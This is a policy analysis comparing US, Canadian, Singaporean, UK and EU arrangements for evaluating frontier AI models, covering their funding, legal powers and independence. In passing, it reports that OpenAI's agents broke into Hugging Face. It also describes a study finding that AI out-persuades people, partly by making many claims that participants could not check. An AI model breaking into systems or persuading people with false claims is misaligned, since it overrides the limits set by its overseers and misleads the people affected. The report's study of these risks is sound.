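In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argued that one official should not both set a standard and decide which models meet it. If the NSA's benchmark gave models poor tools and a dangerous model scored below the threshold as a result, the people who designed the test would also decide whether to trust the score.

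This criticism mostly holds, because the NSA director helps to build the test and also makes the final determination. The order leaves some doubt about whether that "determination" means the threshold, the verdict on a particular model, or both, but the director makes it on any reading. The order does divide the power slightly more than the criticism suggests, because the Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark.

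The Federation would have the Defense Department appoint existing FFRDCs as third-party assessors. It names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

All four have worked on AI and cyber security and already have secure premises and technical staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which are not in the order.

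According to the Federation, these centers have no stake in the outcome because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from developers. That is a good argument that they are independent of OpenAI or Anthropic, but a much weaker one that they are independent of the NSA. All four hold contracts with the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, and the NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing. The Federation counts these working relationships as an advantage, which they are for gaining access to secrets.

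An FFRDC that called the NSA's benchmark unsound would be criticizing an agency with influence over its future work. The sponsor decides whether to renew the contract, and critics have complained that agencies explain these renewals poorly and do not consider alternatives carefully enough. The FFRDC could still catch honest mistakes, which the NSA would presumably want to hear about in private, but it would be less likely to expose a problem the agency wanted to hide.

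The Defense Department could reduce the conflict by leaving out the center that the NSA sponsors. It could also let the assessors send their findings to CAISI or the congressional intelligence committees, so the NSA would not be the only reader. A center sponsored by another department would be even more independent, but might need new contracts and clearances.

Adding another assessor would also take time. The Federation considers the delay manageable but does not estimate its length. If the assessment had to fit within the 30 days, the center would need to prepare its tests and approved computers in advance, and would probably have to work alongside the NSA rather than after it.

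### A National AI Laboratory for the Commerce Department

The Federation of American Scientists' other plan, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new FFRDC devoted to AI. The laboratory would develop better methods for measuring models and turn those methods into standards. It would also test American and foreign models for security problems such as jailbreaks, hidden backdoors and leaks of sensitive data. In addition, it would advise on export controls and respond quickly to urgent developments. Most of this work needs no classified information, though some staff would need clearances.

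Hiring is the main reason for choosing an FFRDC. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that applies to most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. An FFRDC could pay more than the cap and also let researchers publish freely. The Federation thinks the freedom to publish would attract people who feel constrained by their employers' commercial plans. This is plausible, because some researchers have taken large pay cuts to move from industry to universities.

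The Federation says a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. That is roughly $186,000 per employee, which has to cover buildings, equipment and administration as well as pay. A laboratory with the same budget could therefore approach industry salaries only with far fewer staff, especially since it would also spend millions on computing.

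Setting up a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) would take about 18 months, judging by recent ones. The Commerce Department announced its plan for a cyber-security center in April 2013 and awarded the contract to MITRE 17 months later. Before an agency creates an FFRDC, federal rules require it to show that existing sources cannot meet the need.

The Federation's October paper recommends the Software Engineering Institute, an existing center, as an assessor of frontier models, but its laboratory proposal rejects the institute as too focused on defence to do the broad evaluations that NIST needs. Both papers could be right, because the NSA's scheme covers only cyber capability. But if existing centers assessed models for the NSA successfully, the Commerce Department would find it harder to argue that it needed a new one.

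The laboratory would also share CAISI's conflict of interest, since Commerce would want it to find flaws in American models while helping American companies sell AI abroad.

### The AI Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), S. 2938, on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department a legal right that neither the NSA nor CAISI has, to obtain the information it needs.

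The bill applies to any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The system's developer would have to join an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and hand over whatever the department needed for the tests, which could include the code, the training data and the model's weights. A developer that did not comply could not release the system, even as an open model. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation.

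The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme. The programme would offer standardized, classified tests with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and give each developer a formal report. Within 360 days, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which it would update every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

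The release ban applies only to developers that have not taken part in the testing or have not provided the required information. A developer could therefore comply fully, receive an alarming report and still release the model. However, the bill sets no time limit for the testing, and "participate" could mean waiting until the department has finished. A company might then face a long delay even though the department has no explicit power to reject its model.

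The threshold is public, so a developer would know before training whether the law applied. But it is based on computing power, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A dangerous model trained more efficiently could fall below it. The energy secretary could not change the definition without a new act of Congress.

Congress has shown little sign of passing the bill. As of June 2026, the last recorded action on it was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced (LegisLetter's *S. 2938*). In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the House would not act before a six-week recess and that Trump had dismissed the need for regulation. By the end of that month, Hawley was promoting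 a different bill, on companies' liability for harm their agents do (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). S. 2938 will lapse in January if Congress has not passed it by then.

Competing plans would give the job to the Commerce Department, so the Energy Department may not run the testing even if Congress makes it compulsory. The Frontier Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would create an under secretary for AI security who could license independent organizations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senate leaders were also discussing whether to let the secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan,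 *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

### Speed, power and secrecy compared

| Plan | Time to start | Power over developers | What stays secret | Who checks the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | 60 days for the framework | None to compel access | Benchmark and threshold; the framework is also unpublished | Other agencies that the NSA director consults |
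| FFRDCs as assessors | No date given; contracts already exist | None beyond the order | Benchmark and threshold | FFRDCs that the Defense Department or the NSA sponsors |
| National AI Laboratory | About 18 months | None | Some security work | Commerce, with oversight from CAISI |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | 90 days after enactment | Ban on release without participation; daily fines | The tests themselves | Congress, plus outside assessors where feasible |

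The starting times cover different amounts of work. The White House met its deadline because 60 days is enough to write a procedure. The Energy Department could announce a programme within 90 days, but it would still have to find engineers who can bring out a model's full abilities, and the bill provides no money for them. The 18-month timeline for the National AI Laboratory is more realistic because it includes choosing an operator, but the laboratory would then need more time to recruit.

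The Act is the only one of the four that would solve the problem of access. It would also do the most to inform people outside the executive branch, because Congress would receive an analysis of the results every year, though it could not publish the classified parts. But the Act provides for independent assessments only "to the extent feasible", and the Energy Department could decide that few outsiders were suitable.

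These plans could be combined. For example, Congress could give CAISI the legal right to test new models and let an FFRDC supply some of the specialists. The laboratory on its own would still need each developer's permission, as CAISI does now.

### The case against a new institution

A new laboratory would compete for the same few experts as CAISI, the Energy Department's laboratories and the existing FFRDCs, which is the strongest practical objection to creating one. For its first year or two, it might weaken their testing while doing little of its own. It would also need knowledgeable supervisors. The Federation wants CAISI to provide them, but even the small version of the laboratory would have a larger budget than CAISI's $10 million a year.

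FFRDCs also tend to expand beyond their original purpose. The Federation acknowledges past concerns about this, and about micromanagement after the Energy Department tightened supervision of its laboratories. An AI laboratory responsible for standards, exports, security and basic research would start with a very broad mission, and testing new models at short notice could easily be given lower priority than its other work.

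Congress could instead give the money to CAISI, which already has agreements with developers and could put the money to use immediately. The bill to give the center a permanent legal basis would make this easier. More money would not free CAISI from federal pay and hiring rules, though, and the Federation is right that those rules limit whom it can recruit.

Commerce could get some of the benefits of an FFRDC sooner through the cyber-security center that MITRE already runs for it. That center focuses on security rather than general model evaluation, so it could not do everything the Federation wants. But it could take on a small team of frontier-model testers under CAISI's direction. If that team attracted people CAISI could not hire, Commerce would have much better evidence for building a full laboratory.

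## Canada and Singapore: funding universities to do the research

Canada and Singapore leave much of their AI safety research to universities. Canada's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2024, passes a large part of its budget to a charity that funds academics. Singapore made an existing university research centre its national institute. Both institutes work on testing methods and take part in joint exercises with other countries, but neither appears to have tested an unreleased frontier model for a developer.

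### How Canada divides the money

Canada's institute and the US center are separate bodies that share the initials CAISI, and both belong to the international network of government testing bodies. The Canadian institute's initial budget was C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). That is C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the UK AI Security Institute's annual budget. An office in the federal innovation department handles policy and relations with other countries, and two outside organizations run the research.

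The Canadian government gave C$27 million to CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research), a charity that funds academics, to lead an independent programme, according to Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026). If that money comes out of the original C$50 million, C$23 million remains for the office and all the other research.

CIFAR's programme is "investigator-led", meaning academics propose the research questions. In June 2025 CIFAR announced ten Catalyst Grants, each worth C$100,000 for one year and supporting up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, 2025). In November it added two longer collaborations, called Solution Networks. One deals with AI-generated material in the justice system, and the other with models that work poorly for speakers of some dialects.

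The 12 projects received C$2.4 million in total. The Catalyst Grants account for C$1 million of that, so the two networks averaged about C$700,000 each. If CIFAR spread its C$27 million evenly over five years, it would spend C$5.4 million a year, more than twice what it awarded in 2025. A slow first year is normal for a grant programme, but CIFAR will have to find good projects faster.

Few of the projects resemble frontier testing. Davidson highlights a tool for detecting disinformation campaigns and work on protecting vulnerable users of companion chatbots. The project closest to frontier testing is a study by the Vector Institute in Toronto of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models.

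A council of researchers guides the programme. Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* lists nine members and two co-directors, most of them from Canada's three national AI institutes. The co-directors work at Vector and at Mila in Montréal, which also run two of the projects Davidson highlights. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it creates a professional conflict of interest unless members stay out of decisions about their own institutions.

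The other organization is the National Research Council, a federal research body that carries out projects the government chooses. The institute had started 13 of these projects by late 2025, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. They cover deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous agents, and new benchmarks and evaluations. The government can tell the council to find out whether a particular model can help with a cyber-attack, whereas with CIFAR it would depend on an academic proposing that question.

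In June 2026 the government promised C$50 million to expand the institute, partly for model evaluations (Blakes, *Canada's AI for All Strategy*). The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) said the evaluations would be "transparent". BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* gives the same amount but doesn't say whether it is in addition to the 2024 money. It probably is, since the original funding still had about three years to run.

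In December the AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced another C$2 million for the institute's research on cyber defence. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reported that the announcement came days after an attack on a federal export-control system affected at least 4,600 people and organizations. Canada is investing far more, C$150 million, in one outside effort, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026).

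### What the Canadian institute has tested

When Canada launched the institute, officials had not decided whether to seek access to models before release, according to The Logic. The institute has no regulatory powers, so developers would have had to agree to give it access. In July 2026 the institute's page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, mentioned joint tests with other countries but no pre-release test. The institute published its first blog post that month, on what information evaluators should share about their results.

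The joint tests include multilingual exercises led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Canada covered Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Companies may test these languages less thoroughly than English, so a safeguard that works in English could fail in Telugu without anyone noticing. Canadian universities can find native speakers more easily than most developers, and the work does not require classified information.

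The institute's most prominent assignment was about a company's conduct more than a model's abilities. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT because of worrying conversations but had not told the police. In March Solomon said he would ask the institute to examine OpenAI's model and advise his office, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026).

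Solomon later made conflicting statements about access. On 10 April he said the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report (CityNews, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). On 30 April he said the two sides were still working out what OpenAI would provide, including sensitive information about its algorithms, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. The second account is more credible because it corrects the first. Solomon also said the government had to see this information before it could regulate, so the institute had a real chance to influence a decision. It does not appear to have published the report.

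Canada's federal government also joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing in June 2026, which let it use Mythos, a restricted frontier model, before the general public could (Global News, 2026). Glasswing is meant to help participants find weaknesses in their own computer systems. Canada joined as a user, and its announcement did not mention an evaluation of the model by the institute.

Neither Canada nor Singapore could have tested Mythos 5.1 before its September launch. Anthropic made clear at the time that no organization outside the United States had access, according to a letter from the UK institute's director that Kelly quotes.

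Canada may have a better chance with Cohere, a Canadian AI company that has agreed to collaborate with the institute on research. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported that the same agreement covers using Cohere's AI in government operations. The government is becoming a customer of a company whose models it may test, much like the US laboratories that use Claude and OpenAI's models.

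### How a Singapore university centre became the national institute

Singapore opened the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It was originally set up to research technologies that make digital systems trustworthy, such as methods for analysing data without revealing it. According to iTnews Asia's *Singapore launches centre to research digital trust technologies*, these technologies also included tools for checking that AI performs as expected.

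The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital sector, named the centre as Singapore's AI Safety Institute on 22 May 2024 (Nanyang Technological University, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). The centre already had a host university, a government grant and research under way, so Singapore gained a national institute without the delay of setting up a new organization.

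The S$50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation started in October 2022, according to the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*. It predates the institute by more than a year and a half. The grant covers all of the centre's work and is not a budget for testing frontier models, so comparing it with Canada's C$50 million would overstate what Singapore spends on AI safety.

The institute's four initial areas of interest were testing and evaluation, the safe design and deployment of models, content assurance, and governance. The university centre works with IMDA, so its research can go directly to the officials who write AI policy. Canada's academics work less closely with government because they answer to CIFAR for their grants and choose their own subjects.

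IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* describes plans for joint research, shared practices and training with other countries' institutes. None of these requires access to an unreleased model. Singapore's institute could have a private arrangement with a developer, but public descriptions of its role suggest that it works on methods and joint exercises.

Singapore also wants private companies to do some of the testing. It introduced the AI Verify testing framework in 2022 and later extended it to generative AI (TechNode Global). According to Indiplomacy, it is developing an accreditation programme for third-party testers. A university team could then work on new methods while accredited companies carry out routine checks.

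Singapore has concentrated its work in one centre, which can keep a team together but depends heavily on one grant and one host. Canada has spread its research across more than 55 experts. Many have university posts and would stay in the field if the funding stopped, but a postdoctoral researcher on a one-year grant might have to leave.

### A university study of persuasion

Neither country's institute has published anything on the scale of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a British study released as a preprint in June. The study compared how effectively AI and skilled humans could change people's minds, using four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

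In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Each was randomly assigned to a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that chatted about a neutral subject, and did not learn whether their partner was human. Conversations with persuaders typically lasted 14 minutes. The neutral chats served as the control, so each figure below shows how much more a group of persuaders shifted opinion than the neutral chats did.

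| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Four rounds of the same task | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Choice of issues, three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

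AI moved opinion by about 13 points, more than any of the human groups, even though the best performers in three of those groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters included four world champions. Forty-three debaters came back for coaching, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. When the researchers compared results within each experiment, AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points afterwards. The debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

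The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers then limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The researchers assigned the limits at random, so this is good evidence that length and speed together explain the lead, though it does not show which matters more. They also suggest that AI is more persuasive because it makes more factual claims. This is less certain because it rests on a correlation: among 13 groups of persuaders, those that made more claims changed more minds. Participants were also poor at telling true claims from false ones, so an AI could persuade them with many false claims.

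The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control, Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could lie between 1.5 and 11.6 pence, while the gap of about 15 pence is more certain.

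Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers detected no difference in new donations. All the conversations were between strangers, in writing, and the participants were paid, so the results are weak evidence of how AI would compare with a friend or a doorstep canvasser.

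The UK AI Security Institute paid for the study and supplied engineers. Five of the eight authors worked at the institute, and three of those five also held positions at Oxford. The others came from Oxford, Stanford and the London School of Economics. Ethics boards at Oxford and the institute approved the work. The team used models that companies had already released, so it did not need pre-deployment access.

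It is therefore best seen as a joint project, to which the universities contributed a second ethics review and expertise in designing experiments on people. Its sample size also made it much more precise than the biology trial.

### Britain's grants to academics

The UK institute also funds outside academics, which gives it access to more expertise while its own staff remain responsible for the government's tests. Its grants for "systemic" safety support research on protecting hospitals, financial markets and other systems that use AI. *Systemic AI safety fast grants* says the institute had until then concentrated on the models themselves.

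The UK AI Security Institute chose 20 systemic safety projects from more than 300 applications and gave each up to £200,000, according to its *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. A separate Challenge Fund offers grants of the same size to researchers anywhere in the world for work on problems such as cyber-attacks and ways around safeguards.

The largest programme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects (UK AI Security Institute), an average of roughly £450,000 each. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to Griffin's *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (2026). About one in 13 succeeded, so a government that wanted to fund more of this research would have plenty of applicants.

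Some of the money comes from AI companies. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services as supporters, alongside Canada's institute and several philanthropic funders. OpenAI's commitment of about £5.6 million, reported in Cummings's *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (2026), is about a fifth of the first round.

This is less worrying than a company paying for a test of its own model, because the money goes into a shared fund and most alignment research does not end in a verdict on one company's product. But researchers who hope for another grant might avoid subjects that would embarrass a donor, and nobody would see the projects they never proposed. The institute could reduce this risk by keeping donors out of grant decisions and publishing how it makes them.

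### What universities do well

Academics normally publish their methods as well as their results, which lets others find mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues released their code and enough data to reproduce every result they reported. By contrast, US officials stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and the nuclear laboratories have published almost none of theirs.

Even so, government funding limited what the team could release. They shared only 24 example conversations because the UK institute does not allow transcripts to go to third parties. Many transcripts contain personal information, and someone could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train a more persuasive AI. The restriction is sensible, but it means outsiders can repeat the statistics but can't fully check how the team counted and verified the claims in each conversation. An independent team could still repeat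 the whole experiment with new participants, which would be a better check.

Universities also train the people every other kind of tester needs to hire. Canada's first ten Catalyst Grants could support up to 20 postdoctoral researchers. Keeping them in public research is harder, and those who leave for a company are still useful to the field but no longer independent of that company. In July 2025 CIFAR and the three national institutes warned the government of an "unprecedented global war for AI talent". The government has since put C$24 million into creating 20 research chairs and renewing 22 others, according to BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent*.

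### Where access, secrecy and time get in the way

A university grant does not give academics access to a frontier model. They can buy access to a released one, but only with its normal safeguards in place, and they cannot know whether the company has changed the model during a study.

Rules on nationality could exclude universities from the newest models altogether. When the US restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic shut down all access because it could not reliably keep foreign nationals out (Digital Journal, *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, 2026). A university laboratory would find this at least as hard, since students and researchers from many countries often share machines.

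Weapons tests suit universities even less, because doctoral students need to publish and the results of a test that uses classified information may never become public. A government that wanted a whole university group to do secret work would have to build something closer to a national laboratory. Studies of persuasion, reliability and less common languages avoid this problem.

Funding also limits the kinds of tests researchers can run. The biology trial cost more than 19 times as much as one Catalyst Grant. Researchers who want to run large open models themselves also need enough computing power, so the Alignment Project offers it alongside grants.

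Universities are also too slow to advise on most releases. Hackenburg and colleagues collected data for four large experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 and published in June. That is quick for experiments of this size, but Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded Opus 4.1 before they finished. A government could not delay a release for seven months to wait for such a study, though it could use the results to decide what its own testers should measure in the next model.

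### Ways to give academics better access

One proposed remedy is a "safe harbour", a developer's promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts when they probe a model in good faith and report problems responsibly. This would help academics who study jailbreaks, because their work can look like an attack. It would not give them access to unreleased models or versions without safeguards. The case for a safe harbour depends on whether some researchers now avoid risky subjects, which is plausible. A government could test this by asking applicants which projects they had dropped.

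Access inside the company would help more. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators "deep access" to its systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, they can use source code, training data and saved versions of models, and talk to the engineers. The agreement shows that a developer can open its systems to outsiders when it wants to. It is too early to judge the results, and OpenAI chose the evaluators, none of which is a university.

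A government could ask for one or two academic places in such a scheme and choose the researchers itself. The researchers would need time away from teaching and a prior agreement that the company could remove its secrets from a paper but not the paper's conclusions.

Joint appointments are easier to arrange and have already produced a good study. Three of the persuasion researchers worked for both Oxford and the UK institute, so they could combine academic methods with government money and engineers. The same people could in principle help test unreleased models under the institute's secrecy rules and publish their methods later. Canada could try this through the National Research Council, and Singapore through the centre it already has, but both would first have to persuade a developer to give them a model.

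## The EU AI Office: buying evaluations by tender

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had legal powers that the British and American testers lack. It can demand access to a general-purpose AI model, evaluate it, restrict its availability and fine its provider (the AI Act's term for the company that puts a model on the market). The AI Office, a directorate of the Commission founded in 2024, is responsible for this work.

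A company can challenge the Office's decisions, so officials need evidence that does not come from the company. In 2025 the Office invited tenders for much of the work of building tests to provide that evidence.

### When the Commission can evaluate a model

The Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, before it evaluates a model. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows evaluations on two grounds. The Office can check whether a provider is complying with the law if the information it has already gathered is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, roughly the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, particularly after a formal alert from its panel of scientists.

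When the Office requests access to a model, it must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing. Before making a request, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the provider's own tests and safeguards. If the provider's answers are good enough, the Office may not need to test the model.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access the provider's own employees have, which could include a helpful-only version if the provider keeps one. It can also make the provider switch off logging, which the UK AI Security Institute can only request.

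Neither text sets aside time for testing before a release, whereas the US executive order sets aside 30 days. A consultation followed by a formal request would be hard to fit into the days or few weeks that companies usually leave before a launch. In an emergency the Commission can order a provider to keep a model off the market, but only if the provider appears to have broken the Act, so a worrying test result alone would not be enough.

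Before the Commission can fine a provider, the provider has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, in a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's file if they agree to keep it confidential. The Commission can withhold confidential information and its own internal documents, but it may have to disclose some of this material to prove its case. It could therefore have to choose between using a secret test as evidence and keeping the test questions secret.

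The Commission's known formal steps are preparatory. It began recruiting enforcement staff in July and adopted the regulation on access on 20 July. The regulation took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves did. It is unclear whether the Commission has demanded access to any model since then.

### What the Office put out to tender

The tender was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The values of its six lots, listed by the procurement adviser SamuelK (2025) in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, add up to the same sum. These were the amounts on offer, so the winners may have bid less. The Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund, funded the tender, and bids were due by 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

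| Lot | Subject | Value at the call | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, with SecureBio and SaferAI |
| 2 | Cyber-attacks | €2 million | Unconfirmed |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million | Unconfirmed |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Lead unconfirmed; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group |
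| 6 | Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | Unconfirmed |

The first five lots have nearly the same tasks, according to *Belgija*, a copy of the European Commission's tender notice on a Lithuanian website. Contractors hold workshops with the Office to work out how each kind of harm could happen and what thresholds should apply. They build new tests that are "private to the Commission" and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure for assessing risks and regularly brief the Office on new models and elicitation techniques. The Office can order red teaming and uplift studies when it needs them.

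The contractors thus develop the tests and may also run some of them. FAR.AI (2026), in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, expects its work to include assessments of frontier models. The contractors also have some influence over how the Office judges the results, because they help to set in advance the thresholds that largely determine what a score means. If a threshold is too high, officials could apply it correctly and still miss a dangerous model.

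FAR.AI is a nonprofit that does research on AI safety. Its partners SecureBio and SaferAI specialize in biological threats and risk modelling, respectively, and the team has three subcontractors. Technopolis Group, which won the sociotechnical lot, is a policy consultancy that had already helped the Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose models. Its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists four partner organizations and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis held its first project meeting in January 2026, and both contracts run for about three years.

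If all six lots last that long, the Office is spending about €3 million a year on them. That is roughly 4% of the UK institute's annual budget, though the comparison leaves out the Office's own staff. Lot 1 has to cover four kinds of weapon for €1.8 million. A single study like the $1.9 million biology trial would use up most of it, so the uplift studies the Office orders will probably have to be much smaller.

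Keeping the new tests private does not settle who owns the copyright, or whether a contractor may reuse its methods for another customer. That matters in the case of SecureBio (2026), which already had a contract to build biological tests for CAISI, the US testing center. Its experience is useful to the Commission, but if the EU and the US end up with similar tests that share the same mistakes, matching results would be weak confirmation.

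### How independent the experts have to be

The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, take them directly from its scientific panel, or hire them through procurement. Winning part of the 2025 tender does not automatically make a company an independent expert in this legal sense, but the Commission could appoint it as one.

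When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts over at least the previous 12 months with the provider whose model it wants to test and with any other provider. Experts must declare their interests, and the provider can object to them.

The July regulation does not ban experts who have worked for a developer. A strict ban would be difficult in practice, because people who know how to test frontier models often learned by testing them for developers. But a flexible rule works only if officials apply it well, and the public may never learn how much weight they gave to a particular contract.

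The European Commission also considers any earlier evaluations an expert has done for the Commission itself. This makes sense if the worry is that the expert has come to depend on the Commission for income. It could also hinder the Office, which will want to rehire people who already know its tests.

The regulation also does not require the Commission's own evaluators to report a later job with an AI company, though they must remain independent during their appointment. It does require the outside experts who read the file on a provider's behalf to inform the Commission if they take a job with that provider or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation's end. A similar duty for the Commission's evaluators would impose little burden, and it would help to show whether some of them had reason to be lenient towards a future employer.

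### What the Commission keeps in-house

The Office plans to do some of the testing itself. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026) estimates that there will be about 40 openings for contract staff in 2027 to strengthen enforcement of the AI Act. The technology specialists among them will develop benchmarks, run evaluations and investigate possible breaches of the Act. The others will be lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so well under 40 of the new staff will be testers.

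The terms are modest for people with such scarce skills. The first contract lasts one year, and the Office can extend it to a total of six years. Candidates must be EU citizens, speak two EU languages and pass a general selection test. The Office warned that it could postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on EU budget negotiations.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and national authorities. Its members can alert the Office to systemic risks, advise on which models the strictest rules should cover and help develop evaluation methods, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), a German research institute with two researchers on the panel. An alert can give the Office grounds for an evaluation, so the panel has more formal influence than most advisory bodies. But the panel is not a standing team that could spend several weeks red-teaming a model at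 short notice.

Separately, the Commission's Joint Research Centre is due to build a secure testing platform with ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency, in the last quarter of 2026. Staff will use it to test whether AI systems are suitable for cyber-security work, according to *EU Unveils Cybersecurity and AI Action Plan*, a blog post by the security company Bright Defense. Those tests will mostly assess whether defenders can rely on a tool, so the platform will not replace tests of what an attacker could do with a frontier model.

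The action plan behind the platform, which the Commission presented on 7 July, would also establish an EU capacity to evaluate advanced models (MLex's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity, AI sets out model evaluations* (2026)). Providers could use its results as evidence that they are managing their risks, while the AI Office would keep the power to enforce the law. If the plan goes ahead, the EU could get test results from the new capacity, the Office's staff and the contractors. All three would need to share methods, or the Office might receive conflicting scores for the same model without knowing why.

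### Why a contract cannot fully describe a good test

*The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, explains the main risk of buying public services. Contracts are incomplete because a buyer cannot write down everything it means by quality. The paper's main example is prisons. A private operator can save money by hiring less experienced guards, and a contract cannot easily specify how well guards should handle a violent prisoner.

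In their model, a supplier receives a fixed price and can put effort *e* into cutting costs. This saves *c(e)* but also lowers quality by an amount worth *b(e)* to the buyer, in ways that the contract does not cover. For society as a whole, the supplier should stop cutting when another euro's worth of effort brings a net gain of only one euro:

*c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*

A private supplier keeps the savings and does not bear the loss of quality, so it cuts costs until *c′(e) = 1*, which is too far. A public employee needs the government's approval for a change and gets only part of the benefit, so they cut costs too little.

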